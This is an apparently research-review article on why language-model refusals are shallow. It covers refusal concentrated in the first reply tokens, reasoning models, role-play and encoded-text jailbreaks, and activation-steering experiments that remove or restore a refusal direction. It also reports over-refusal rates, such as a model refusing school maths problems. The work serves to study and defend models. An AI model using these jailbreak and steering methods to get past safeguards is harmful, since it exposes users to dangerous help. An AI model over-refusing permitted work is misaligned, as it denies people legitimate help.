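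The training had little measured effect on the model's general performance. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, and some rose. But none of these tests measures over-refusal, which was the main drawback of the past-tense patch. The researchers had to add their examples to a finished chat model because Meta has not published its training pipeline. Including them from the start might give different results.

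A second experiment protected the opening of the reply during further training, rather than extending safety beyond it. Further training on 100 harmful examples normally raises Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, strong on the first five tokens and weak on the rest, and the rate rose to only 4.6%. With a weak penalty on every token it reached 86.2%, so the protection came from the strong penalty on the first five. A strong penalty on every token also kept the model safe, but it prevented useful learning. After training on school mathematics, the model scored 2.1% with that penalty and 37.4% when only the opening had the strong penalty.

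This experiment is probably the paper's best evidence that refusals of direct requests depend on the opening of the reply, because it changes how strongly the opening is protected and measures the effect on refusals. Recovery training was less effective against the same harmful examples, leaving the rate at 55.2%.

### Newer chat models

*FalseReject* (2025), a study of over-refusal, includes the closest repetition of the original measurement. The researchers measured how far the official chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and versions they trained themselves, diverged from their base models. After the first five tokens, the official Gemma and Llama models were much closer to their base models than the newly trained versions were. The newly trained Qwen also diverged more than the official version, both in the opening and later.

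That fits the earlier finding, but the researchers measured divergence on refusals, not on harmful answers. A base model already continues a refusal well once the refusal has begun, so even a chat model that can stop halfway through a burglary guide could show low divergence late in a refusal. The new versions had also learned to answer requests that only look harmful, so some of their high divergence could reflect a shift away from refusing. The researchers interpret the high divergence as deeper alignment, and they report that the new versions resisted several attacks, including attacks on the opening of the reply, at least as well as the originals.

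Two studies from late 2026 describe training that produces a different profile. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls current models shallow, citing Qi and colleagues, and trains the model to assess a request before committing to an answer. It compares the resulting model with both the base model and an unaligned counterpart, which helps to separate the effect of safety from that of format. Both the aligned and the unaligned model differed from the base model from the first token onwards, because the base model starts answering at once. The difference between the aligned and unaligned models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The training had moved the peak to a later and probably more useful place but had not removed it.

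For a reasoning model, *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a divergence that stays high throughout the reply on safety data and very low on general data. The low divergence on general data suggests that the training didn't simply change how the model writes about everything. Safety training therefore commonly, but not inevitably, concentrates divergence early in the reply.

### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer, which should give it time to detect a harmful request and switch to refusing. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether this happens in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one refused and one answered request, the classifier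 ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. A classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

Ri and colleagues cut each chain of thought short at several points and had the model write eight final answers from each point. After only 20% of the reasoning, the eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. The reasoning often looked like deliberation, leaning one way and then the other, but about 74% of these shifts came when the outcome was already nearly fixed. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, and it did not improve any model's results on both harmful and harmless requests.

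*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, in four open models, holding one particular chain of thought fixed made the outcome much less variable. The researchers concluded that the decision does not come entirely before the reasoning. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible, because different chains of thought can lead the same request to different outcomes while each chain settles its outcome early. A fifth of a long chain of thought may also be hundreds of tokens, which is much longer than "I cannot".

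*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These models nearly always began with an agreeable word such as "Okay", even when they later refused, so the first word revealed little about the outcome. But replacing it with a single safety-related token cut the rate of harmful replies to direct requests from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Longer safety-related openings, of up to eight tokens, were not consistently better.

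The researchers then trained an artificial token for that position, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It brought the two rates down to 4.8% and 2.2%, but it also raised errors on XSTest, their measure of over-refusal, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen model. A token trained the same way but placed before the request did not help.

Other reasoning models lose the refusal later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that poorly aligned models keep a strong internal tendency to refuse through much of their reasoning, then lose it in the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and the reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or no such drop. Refusal can therefore fail either when a model begins its reasoning or when it begins its answer.

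These experiments mostly measure internal signals or change the reply. Of these, only *SAVeR²* compares next-token probabilities before and after safety training. The experiments show that early tokens still strongly influence refusal in reasoning models. This is related to what Qi and colleagues found, but it is not the same result.

### From the opening to role-play

Models may comply in role-play because a reply that starts in character is already past the point where a refusal would normally begin. Qi and colleagues did not test this in their main experiments, which changed the reply but not the framing of the request. Their results are direct evidence that the effect of safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, but only indirect evidence about which kinds of request the training covers.

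Their appendix comes closer by testing jailbreak prompts shared online. Recovery training cut the success rate from 4.0% to zero, but the rate was already so low that there was little room for improvement. The same training was much less effective against requests disguised as programming tasks, where success fell from 82.5% to 53.5%. A deeper refusal evidently doesn't help much if the model never starts to refuse such requests.

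Successful jailbreaks usually change the opening of the reply. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, collected pairs in which a model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak version. The two replies began with the same word in only 10.0% of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.5% of 1,504 pairs for Gemma-2-2B. The opening explanation predicts this, but so would almost any other, since an answer is unlikely to start like a refusal. For a few types of jailbreak, the first word was usually the same, so a changed first word cannot be necessary in every case.

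A better test is to repair the opening and see whether the refusal returns. The learned token from Yang and colleagues does roughly this. It removed at least 90% of harmful replies to direct requests in both R1-trained models. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, it removed only a little over half, lowering the rates from 50.8% to 23.2% in one model and from 52.7% to 24.9% in the other. Fine-tuning the whole model on similar data lowered the WildJailbreak rates further, to 7.8% and 15.1%, though with more over-refusal. The opening therefore seems to account for part of a disguise's effect, and changes elsewhere in the model can counter some of the rest.

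Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often act before the reply, by changing the model's assessment of whether the request is harmful. In role-play, the internal distinction that Chowdhury and colleagues measured also fades before the reply begins. On either account, the framing changes the model's internal state before it generates the first token, so an opening in character results at least partly from that change, even if it also helps the rest of the reply continue the same way.

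## Experiments inside the network

To see what role-play changes inside a model, researchers record its activations on the same requests with and without a role-play frame, and look for a pattern that accompanies refusal. They then edit that pattern to test whether it controls refusal, though an edit can also push the model into states that no prompt would produce.

### Finding a direction and testing it

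A chat model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers, called activations. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The numbers define a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and an activation direction is a line through that space along which one property varies.

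The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, gave two models 450 harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 ordinary instructions, and recorded the state $h$ at the last token before the reply. Their refusal direction is

$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

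Averaging removes most of the differences between individual requests and keeps the differences between the two sets, which may include more than refusal. AdvBench requests are often about crime, unlike most ordinary instructions, so this direction probably also reflects topic. Using harmless counterparts on the same topic, like those Chowdhury and colleagues wrote, reduces the problem.

Two edits test what a direction does:

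$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \hat r \qquad\text{and}\qquad h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

Adding the direction moves the model's internal state along it by an amount $\alpha$. Removing the direction deletes the part of the state that lies along it and leaves the rest alone. For a state of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0), adding with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 4) and removing gives (0, 4). If adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, the direction influences refusal. Almost any large edit can damage a model, so researchers usually repeat the test with a random direction and check that the replies still make sense.

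Researchers edit a network's internal signals as well as reading them because a signal can be easy to read without influencing the model's behavior. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, which carries information from token to token in a running memory. Most language models are transformers, which instead use attention to let each token draw directly on earlier ones. One quantity inside Falcon-Mamba separated harmful from harmless requests very well, but when they froze it at its average value, the refusal rate changed little, from 91.7% to 95.8% in a small test of 24 replies.

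### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in transformer chat models. Removing this direction weakened refusal, and adding it strengthened refusal. Machine-optimized attack strings suppressed the same direction. These results are the main evidence for calling refusal shallow, in the sense that it depends on one signal.

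Zhao and colleagues showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. The harmfulness signal appears at the instruction's tokens, and the refusal signal at the tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgment that the request was harmful. HARC, a 2026 training method, is meant to link the two signals.

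Codestral-Mamba, a programming model with little safety training, rarely refused anything, yet Bosco and Srinivasan could separate harmful from harmless requests in its activations almost perfectly. Adding the supposed refusal direction never produced a refusal at any strength that left the text coherent. The model seems to have had a harmfulness signal but no refusal behaviour for it to trigger.

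Wollschläger and colleagues later identified several refusal directions that act independently, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). Subtracting averages always produces exactly one direction, so it can't show that a model has only one.

### The contrast fades before the reply begins

Chowdhury and colleagues used their harmful requests and harmless twins to follow the harm signal through a framed prompt. They measured it in two places: over the words of the request, and at the few formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn. In each place they subtracted the mean state on the harmless twins from the mean state on the harmful requests. Write $r$ for this contrast without a frame and $\delta$ for the contrast with one. The score

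$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

is 1 if the frame leaves the contrast at full strength in its original direction, and 0 if nothing remains along that direction. The researchers included only requests that the model refused when asked directly, and compared those that lost their refusal inside the frame with those that kept it. The table gives the range over Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

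| Where, and what happened to the refusal | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Over the request, refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Start of the reply, refusal lost | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Start of the reply, refusal kept | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

A role-play frame cuts the contrast to less than half even when the model still refuses, and the contrast is a further 0.15 to 0.21 lower when the model stops refusing. This would fit the idea, from the behavioural experiments, that a model complies once its tendency to refuse falls below a threshold.

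Some of the groups behind the third row are very small. Under the academic frame, Llama still refused only four AdvBench requests, and Gemma refused none. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one shared reference contrast, leaving out the smallest groups. The gap remained, at 0.22 to 0.45 depending on the model and cutoff. Qwen3-14B refused nothing inside the frames, so the comparison could not be made for it, but its contrast at the start of the reply was also very weak, at 0.07 on AdvBench and 0.09 on HarmBench.

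With the framing, the contrast vector mostly gets shorter, though its direction also changes. On AdvBench, its length at the start of the reply was 17% to 29% of its length without the framing, compared with 88% to 99% over the request.

A transformer's design guarantees part of this pattern. The model reads from left to right, so instructions placed after the request cannot change the activations over the request. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request and could have weakened the contrast there, so its survival is informative about those parts of the frame. The score measures a difference between averages, and even if that difference is small, a good classifier might still find the information at the start of the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as an attenuation and don't claim to have found a broken connection.

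The missing system messages probably didn't cause this either, since Gemma never had one and still scored 0.80 over the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, with scores of 0.74 and 0.07 for requests that went from refusal to harmful compliance, but the researchers only recorded activations in that model. All the editing experiments described here used models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Editing requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the leading closed models.

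### Putting the refusal back

If the faded contrast matters, restoring it should bring refusals back. Chowdhury and colleagues took the difference between the unframed and framed contrasts, $r - \delta$, and added it to framed harmful prompts at the tokens that open the reply, one layer at a time. At the best setting, Llama refused every request it had stopped refusing under the framing, in all four frames and on both collections. Gemma refused 76% to 100% of such requests, and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100%. Qwen3's results were erratic; on AdvBench, the edit raised its refusal rate by almost 100 percentage points in the security-exercise and historical frames, but by 0.2 points in the military one.

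The reverse edit weakened the original contrast in unframed requests. It stopped up to 96.8% of refusals in Qwen2.5, but no more than 6.4% in Qwen3 on AdvBench.

The edits went further than "restore" and "remove" suggest. Adding $r - \delta$ once would return the average contrast to its unframed value, but the settings that worked best for making the models refuse added it 1.5 to 3 times over. The reverse edits, which made the models comply, had strengths of 2 to 3. A strength of 1 removes the component, and a strength of 2 reverses its sign but keeps its size. The researchers also chose the best layer and strength on the same requests they had used to compute the directions, which they acknowledge makes these tests exploratory.

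A stricter test used settings fixed in advance and 258 reserved requests, although earlier analyses had already used most of these requests. The edit was meant to undo the scenario's effect. It added the mean state without the scenario minus the mean state with it. The prompt stayed the same and contained no persona. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Harmful compliance, harmful requests | Refusal, harmless twins |
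|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

The edit prevented a lot of harm, but it also made Gemma refuse most of the harmless requests. In the military frame, at one of the tested layers, Gemma refused 100% of the harmless requests, yet its useful replies to them rose from 9.3% to 43.4%. This happened because many refusals offered a safe alternative, while the unedited replies had mostly been repetitive or off-topic.

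Llama's figure averages two neighbouring layers with very different results. At one layer, the edit raised refusals of harmful requests by about 31 points and refusals of harmless ones by less than one. At the next, the increases were 87 and 66 points. The same vector is added for every request, so any selectivity must come from the model's internal state before the edit. Perhaps framed harmful requests already bring the model closer to refusing than their harmless counterparts do, so a moderate change makes it refuse only the harmful ones and a large change makes it refuse both. That would mean the model still has some of the harm signal where the reply begins.

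When the prompt contained a persona, the same kind of edit had a much smaller effect in every model except Gemma. In Llama, for example, harmful compliance fell by only 14.1 points.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li instead started from plain harmful requests and edited the models' internal states rather than using a role-play prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B system instructions to answer everything fully, and contrasting instructions to withhold, deflect and refuse. They called the difference between the mean internal states under the two sets of instructions the "compliant persona" direction. They added this direction at a fairly late layer while the models processed 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, another public collection, and then tried removing it.

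| Edit | Llama: refused / harmful / neither | Qwen: refused / harmful / neither |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 / 1.0 / 1.6% | 69.0 / 5.1 / 25.9% |
| Persona added | 1.6 / 42.2 / 56.2% | 31.9 / 30.0 / 38.0% |
| Added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8 / 1.6 / 1.6% | 67.1 / 6.4 / 26.5% |
| Added, then removed two layers later | 85.9 / 10.2 / 3.8% | 75.7 / 12.8 / 11.5% |
| Added, then removed four layers later | 49.8 / 18.8 / 31.3% | 38.3 / 27.8 / 33.9% |
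| Added, then a random direction removed | 1.6 / 44.4 / 54.0% | 32.3 / 30.4 / 37.4% |

Adding the persona nearly eliminated Llama's refusals, but fewer than half of its replies became harmful. The other 56.2% neither refused nor gave harmful help, and Zhong and Li describe such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic. Under the same edit, all 50 replies to harmless questions stayed coherent, so the edit had not simply broken the model. The effect was weaker in Qwen, partly because Qwen refused only 69.0% of the prompts before the edit.

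The return to 96.8% is the most striking result but the least informative, because the program added the persona vector and immediately removed everything along the same direction, which largely cancels the edit before any later layer can use it. Removal two layers later is a better test because some layers had already processed the added vector. Refusal still returned to 85.9% in Llama, while removing a random direction at the same layer left it at 1.6%. Removal after four layers restored only about half of Llama's refusals, presumably because the persona had already altered other parts of the state. Removing the direction two layers before the addition had no effect, as expected, because the vector had not yet been added.

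Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal under a persona, but the persona then blocks its expression. They tested this by adding the refusal direction to persona-steered models. Adding it at late layers brought Llama's refusal rate back to between 42.8% and 65.5%, while adding it at an earlier layer left the rate at 2.6%, which seems to support the idea that the blocking happens late.

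That last result is hard to interpret because the judges' scores conflict. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked 98.1% of those replies unsafe, yet a GPT-4o judge gave them an average of 0.01 on a scale of harmful detail from 0 to 3. A model steered too hard in two directions at once could produce text with no harmful content and no refusal. Zhong and Li suspect that early addition causes a separate kind of failure, and they base their claim on the removal experiment.

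The persona is also thin, with no name, history or voice. It is defined by contrasting instructions to answer with instructions to refuse, so it is less surprising that its direction affects refusal than it would be for a pirate or a historian. The experiment shows that something other than the usual refusal direction can suppress refusal late in the network. Zhong and Li used no role-play prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether those prompts work the same way.

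### What the model infers about the user

A model's internal representation of the user also affects whether it refuses. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues extracted directions for user traits, such as selfish or altruistic, mostly in Llama-2-13B-Chat. The unedited model answered 39% of 100 harmful requests that had been reworded to make the harm less obvious. Subtracting the "selfish user" direction raised this to 52%, while steering directly against refusal raised it only to about 42%.

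Describing the user in the prompt worked much less well than steering. Only one flattering self-description, curiosity, clearly increased the response rate, and most of the unflattering ones lowered it. The researchers speculate that the model treats users who claim to be virtuous as less trustworthy. Steering can therefore have an effect that the matching words in a prompt do not.

The outcome measure is loose. The study counted a reply as an answer if it started to comply or showed willingness to, even if it contained nothing harmful, and human raters applying a similar standard agreed with one another only modestly. The study also found that 56% of requests yielded an answer when the researchers generated text from earlier layers, but that figure includes every request for which at least one of many layers produced an answer. The best single layer yielded answers to about 40% of requests,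 hardly more than the unedited model.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also examined how the edited model interpreted the requests. They copied its internal state into a new prompt that asked the model to explain the user's motives. After they subtracted the selfish direction, the model described a request for misinformation as a fictional study meant to make readers think. When forced to choose between "good" and "bad" motives, it favoured "good" more strongly than when they added the selfish direction.

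This suggests a different mechanism from the one in the role-play experiments, where the harm signal mostly persisted through the request and faded later. Here, the model seems to interpret the request itself differently. Both could happen in practice, because a persuasive frame might make a request look innocent and also weaken the link between detecting harm and refusing. But the evidence for a changed interpretation is weaker, because an explanation that a model writes from an edited state may partly reflect the edit.

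### The angle between persona and refusal

If role-play works by directly counteracting refusal, the persona direction should point away from the refusal direction. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures this, and is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The three steering studies report cosines that differ even in sign.

| Study | What defines the persona direction | Model and place of measurement | Cosine with refusal |
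|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Li | Instructions to answer, minus instructions to refuse | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | −0.18 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B, residual stream | −0.28 |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | What a role-play frame adds to a harmful request | Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | +0.52 to +0.65 |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B, attention output | +0.08 |
| | | Mistral-7B, residual stream | +0.74 |
| | | Mistral-7B, attention output | −0.11 |
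| | | Falcon-Mamba-7B, layer output | −0.30 |
| | | RWKV-6, layer component's output | −0.49 |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | A selfish user, minus an unselfish one | Llama-2-13B-Chat, a middle layer | +0.88 |

Zhong and Li may be too quick to conclude that the persona can't be cancelling refusal directly. They argue this because the persona and refusal directions are approximately orthogonal, but the cosine between them is −0.18, more than ten times the typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions (about 0.016). Adding a persona vector of length 10 would move the state 1.8 units against refusal. Whether that is enough to stop a refusal depends on how large the refusal component was, which the cosine doesn't measure.

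The conflict plausibly comes from how the studies define the persona direction. Differences in architecture can't explain it, because two of the studies found opposite signs in the residual stream of the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. One persona direction separates answering from refusing, so it ought to lean away from refusal. The other captures what a jailbreak-style frame adds to a harmful request, and such a frame looks suspicious in itself. In support of this reading, Bosco and Srinivasan found that a harm detector trained only on plain requests flagged every harmless request wrapped in a jailbreak template, in both transformers. The frame evidently shifts the state towards "harmful", and a refusal direction computed as harmful minus harmless would pick up the same shift.

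This push could occur alongside the fading contrast that Chowdhury and colleagues measured, although the two studies used different frames. As an invented example, suppose that without a frame, harmless requests score 0 on average along the refusal direction and harmful ones score 10. Inside a frame, they might score 12 and 13. The harmful requests have moved further along the direction, so the frame appears aligned with refusal, but the contrast has fallen from 10 to 1. If the model's refusals depend on that contrast, it could then comply with the harmful requests.

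The measured alignment also depends on where in the network researchers look. The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, while an attention output is what one layer adds. In both transformers, the strong alignment in the residual stream almost vanishes at the attention output. Bosco and Srinivasan measured the other architectures at similar single-layer outputs, so part of the apparent difference between architectures comes from where the measurements were taken.

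The +0.88 cosine similarity for selfish users is probably due in part to the method. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built all their directions from yes-or-no questions, and in that format even the directions for refusing and complying came out similar. But at a cosine of 0.88, the component of one vector perpendicular to the other is still 47% of the vector's length. That leaves room for a real difference between the selfish and refusal directions, which could explain why subtracting the selfish direction had a much larger effect.

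Someone could settle the matter by computing all three kinds of persona direction in one model, at the same layer and token, and comparing each with the same refusal direction.

### Two directions to undo one role-play

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether amplifying refusal alone can undo the effect of role-play. Falcon-Mamba complied with 81.5% of harmful requests framed as role-play. Adding the refusal direction at one layer cut this to 38.0%, while suppressing the persona direction alone cut it only to 79.5%. Doing both cut it to 17.5%.

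Adding the refusal direction at several layers raised the number of replies that opened with a disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200, but the overall success rate was still 30.0%. In 28 replies the model gave a visible disclaimer and then helped. The persona was still in the prompt and seems to have steered these replies back toward compliance. This is some evidence against the idea that role-play works mainly by changing the opening, since some replies turned harmful even after the opening had changed. It is also a problem for Zhong and Li, whose keyword search would count a reply that disclaims and then helps as a refusal.

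The result was similar in Mistral-7B under a stronger persona attack. At the attention output, amplifying refusal alone lowered the attack's success rate from 97.0% to 77.0%, suppressing the persona alone lowered it to 96.0%, and doing both lowered it to 5.0%. Doing both in the residual stream had no effect, because the refusal and persona directions largely coincide there and removing the persona also removed most of the added refusal.

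The combination doesn't always work. Mistral still gave harmful replies 51.0% of the time under the ordinary role-play frame, and the method failed on RWKV-6 and on Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and running memory. These results make it hard to argue that role-play works in every model by weakening a single refusal signal.

### From a direction to a circuit

Manipulating a direction that controls refusal doesn't reveal which parts of the network normally influence it. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for those parts in Llama-3.1-8B, using the security-exercise frame without its persona. They ran each request with and without the scenario and copied selected activations from one run into the other. Because the model produced each copied activation for that same request, this edit is less artificial than adding an average vector, though no prompt would create the resulting mixture.

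Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Copying the outputs of three heads from the run without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads did not reproduce this reduction. Refusals of the harmless twins rose by 0.4 points, so the swap was far more selective than steering. However, replies to the twins were so poor beforehand that the test provides little evidence about whether the swap preserves useful answers. For the response instructions, the most influential part was a feed-forward block in an earlier layer, which processes each token separately. Swapping its output reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points.

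The reverse test, inserting the three heads' outputs from a run with the scenario into a run without it, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so the heads alone can produce only part of the scenario's effect.

The researchers suspected that these heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. The model always refused the first kind of prompt, and copying the heads' outputs from those prompts into analysis prompts cut harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But copying outputs between differently worded analysis prompts also changed compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another. The heads therefore respond at least partly to wording, and what they detect remains unclear.

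An attempt to trace a pathway for the response instructions also failed. If the feed-forward block worked through a group of influential heads two layers later, holding those heads at their usual outputs should have weakened the block's effect. On 32 requests, the effect stayed at 40.6 points. Swapping the block and the heads together had a larger effect, 53.1 points, so both contribute, but these tests did not reveal the route.

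## The argument from training data and conflicting goals

Activations show where a model loses a refusal, but they don't explain why training left refusals so easy to bypass. In 2023, when the leading models included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for several things at once, and a prompt can make them conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, the gap between broad pretraining and narrower safety training.

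### Competing objectives

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues created conflicts between these goals using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. When the prompt told GPT-4 to begin its reply with words that rarely precede a refusal, it answered 7 of the 32 requests, compared with 2 when the required opening was a neutral greeting. When the prompt included rules against the usual language of refusal, GPT-4 answered 8, compared with none when those rules were reversed. With so few requests, the first difference could be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be.

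The RLHF objective given earlier shows how such a conflict can turn out. If training reached its optimum on a prompt $x$, each reply would have a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose for simplicity that the model can only help or refuse, and that refusing earns $\Delta$ more reward. Then

$$\frac{\pi(\text{help})}{\pi(\text{refuse})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{help})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

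In a hypothetical example, the reference model is equally likely to help with a direct request or refuse it, and $\Delta = 10\beta$. The trained model then helps about once in 22,000 replies. If the same request appears in a story where the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to continue in character as to refuse, the trained model helps 4% of the time. If the reward model also rewards staying in character, so that $\Delta$ falls to $5\beta$, the trained model helps 87% of the time.

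Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, blame the KL penalty, because it keeps some probability on every harmful reply that the reference model could give. They changed the penalty by giving the reference model an added instruction to answer ethically on harmful prompts. Averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, harmful compliance fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on part of AdvBench. The gain was modest, and the improved model still complied with 23.5% of HarmBench's direct requests, so the experiment is weak evidence about models with thorough safety training.

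Su and colleagues also prove that an attacker can probably find a jailbreak, but their proof assumes, among other things, that rewording a request can move the model's output a certain distance towards harm. A theory of role-play mainly has to explain why a story moves the output that far, which the proof does not do.

### How role-play can involve both

Wei and colleagues' clearest case of mismatched generalization is encoded text. GPT-4 had learned to read a common encoding, presumably in pretraining, but safety training probably contained few or no encoded requests. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests written in that encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand them.

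Role-play can involve both conflicting goals and a gap in the safety data. In a conflict, the model has learned to refuse this kind of request, but something else outweighs the refusal. Pretraining on novels and scripts makes a character's next line more likely than an apology from an AI, and later training rewards the model for staying in an assigned role, so refusing goes against behavior it was trained to produce. The safety data may also contain few harmful requests addressed to a character, so the model may not have learned to refuse them.

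Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. They tested four role-play prompts popular online. Three of them worked on 50% to 75% of the requests with GPT-4, while none worked on more than 9% with Claude. But Claude also refused a harmless control request inside these prompts, so it had apparently learned to reject the role-play itself rather than judge the request. The training didn't protect Claude from other kinds of attack. At least one of the study's 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

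Models can evidently learn to refuse even when told to stay in character if their training covers the case, which suggests that the conflict between the two goals is less fundamental and coverage more important. To test the two explanations, a researcher could weaken the instruction to stay in character without retraining the model. If refusals return, the model had already learned them and something was outweighing them. The return of refusals as personas faded over long conversations is some evidence for this explanation. If refusals return only after training on framed examples, as they did for past-tense requests, a coverage gap is more likely.

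### What an average reward can hide

The coverage argument starts from the fact that training reduces average harm over the prompts developers use. It puts no separate limit on harm for each kind of prompt. Let $L$ be the average reward lost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training prompts that are framed harmful requests. Then

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{other}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{framed}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_{\text{framed}} \le \frac{L}{\alpha}.$$

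Suppose framed harmful requests are 1 in 10,000 training prompts. A model that fails on all of them and handles everything else perfectly still earns an average reward of 0.9999 out of 1. A rule tied to surface features, such as refusing alarming requests that are stated plainly, could get that score without covering framed requests. A developer who sees only the average reward would need it to exceed 0.99999 to be sure that the model fails on fewer than 10% of framed requests. The training signal is also sparse, since a random batch of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no framed harmful requests.

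Su and colleagues derive a bound with the same factor of $1/\alpha$, but their bound is for pretraining, and $\alpha$ is the share of prompts about harmful subjects. A model that imitates its training text well on average can still imitate a rare part of it badly.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and developers can change the real share. If they raise it to 1 in 100, failing on every framed request carries an average penalty of 0.01. They can also penalize those failures more heavily. Neither change helps with a framing that nobody thought to include, because its share is zero. Combinations make it harder to cover every case, since ten kinds of framing give 45 pairs and 120 triples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that, in tests on one small open model, elements with little effect on their own could defeat refusal when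 combined.

The argument shows that a model could learn a narrower rule than "refuse harmful requests" and still score almost as well in training, but not that it will. That depends on which rule is easier to learn, and the general one might be easier for a model that already represents harm well from pretraining.

### Signs of a surface rule

If refusal depends on surface features, a model should also refuse harmless requests that share them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this by removing the harmful part of each harmful training request and keeping as much of the rest as possible. They took a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been removed and trained it to refuse again. It refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before this training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When training also included ordinary harmless requests and gave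 them most of the weight, it refused 71.4%. That rate fell to 45.4% as the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be less like the originals.

The rewording also made the requests vaguer, so topic and wording changed together. Either way, the model's refusals didn't depend on harmful intent. They may not have depended on alarming words either, since the model refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, even though its training included about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples. When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with 248 harmless ones built from the harmful requests, the refusal rate on the mathematics problems fell to 1.0%, but compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

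Reinforcement learning can produce something similar. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a model as it learned to refuse. In the first 40 steps, reward rose quickly and refusal came to depend more on the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. That dependence then shrank, but over-refusal kept rising, which the researchers attribute to sensitive keywords. After about 100 steps, reward levelled off near its maximum and the training signal became very weak.

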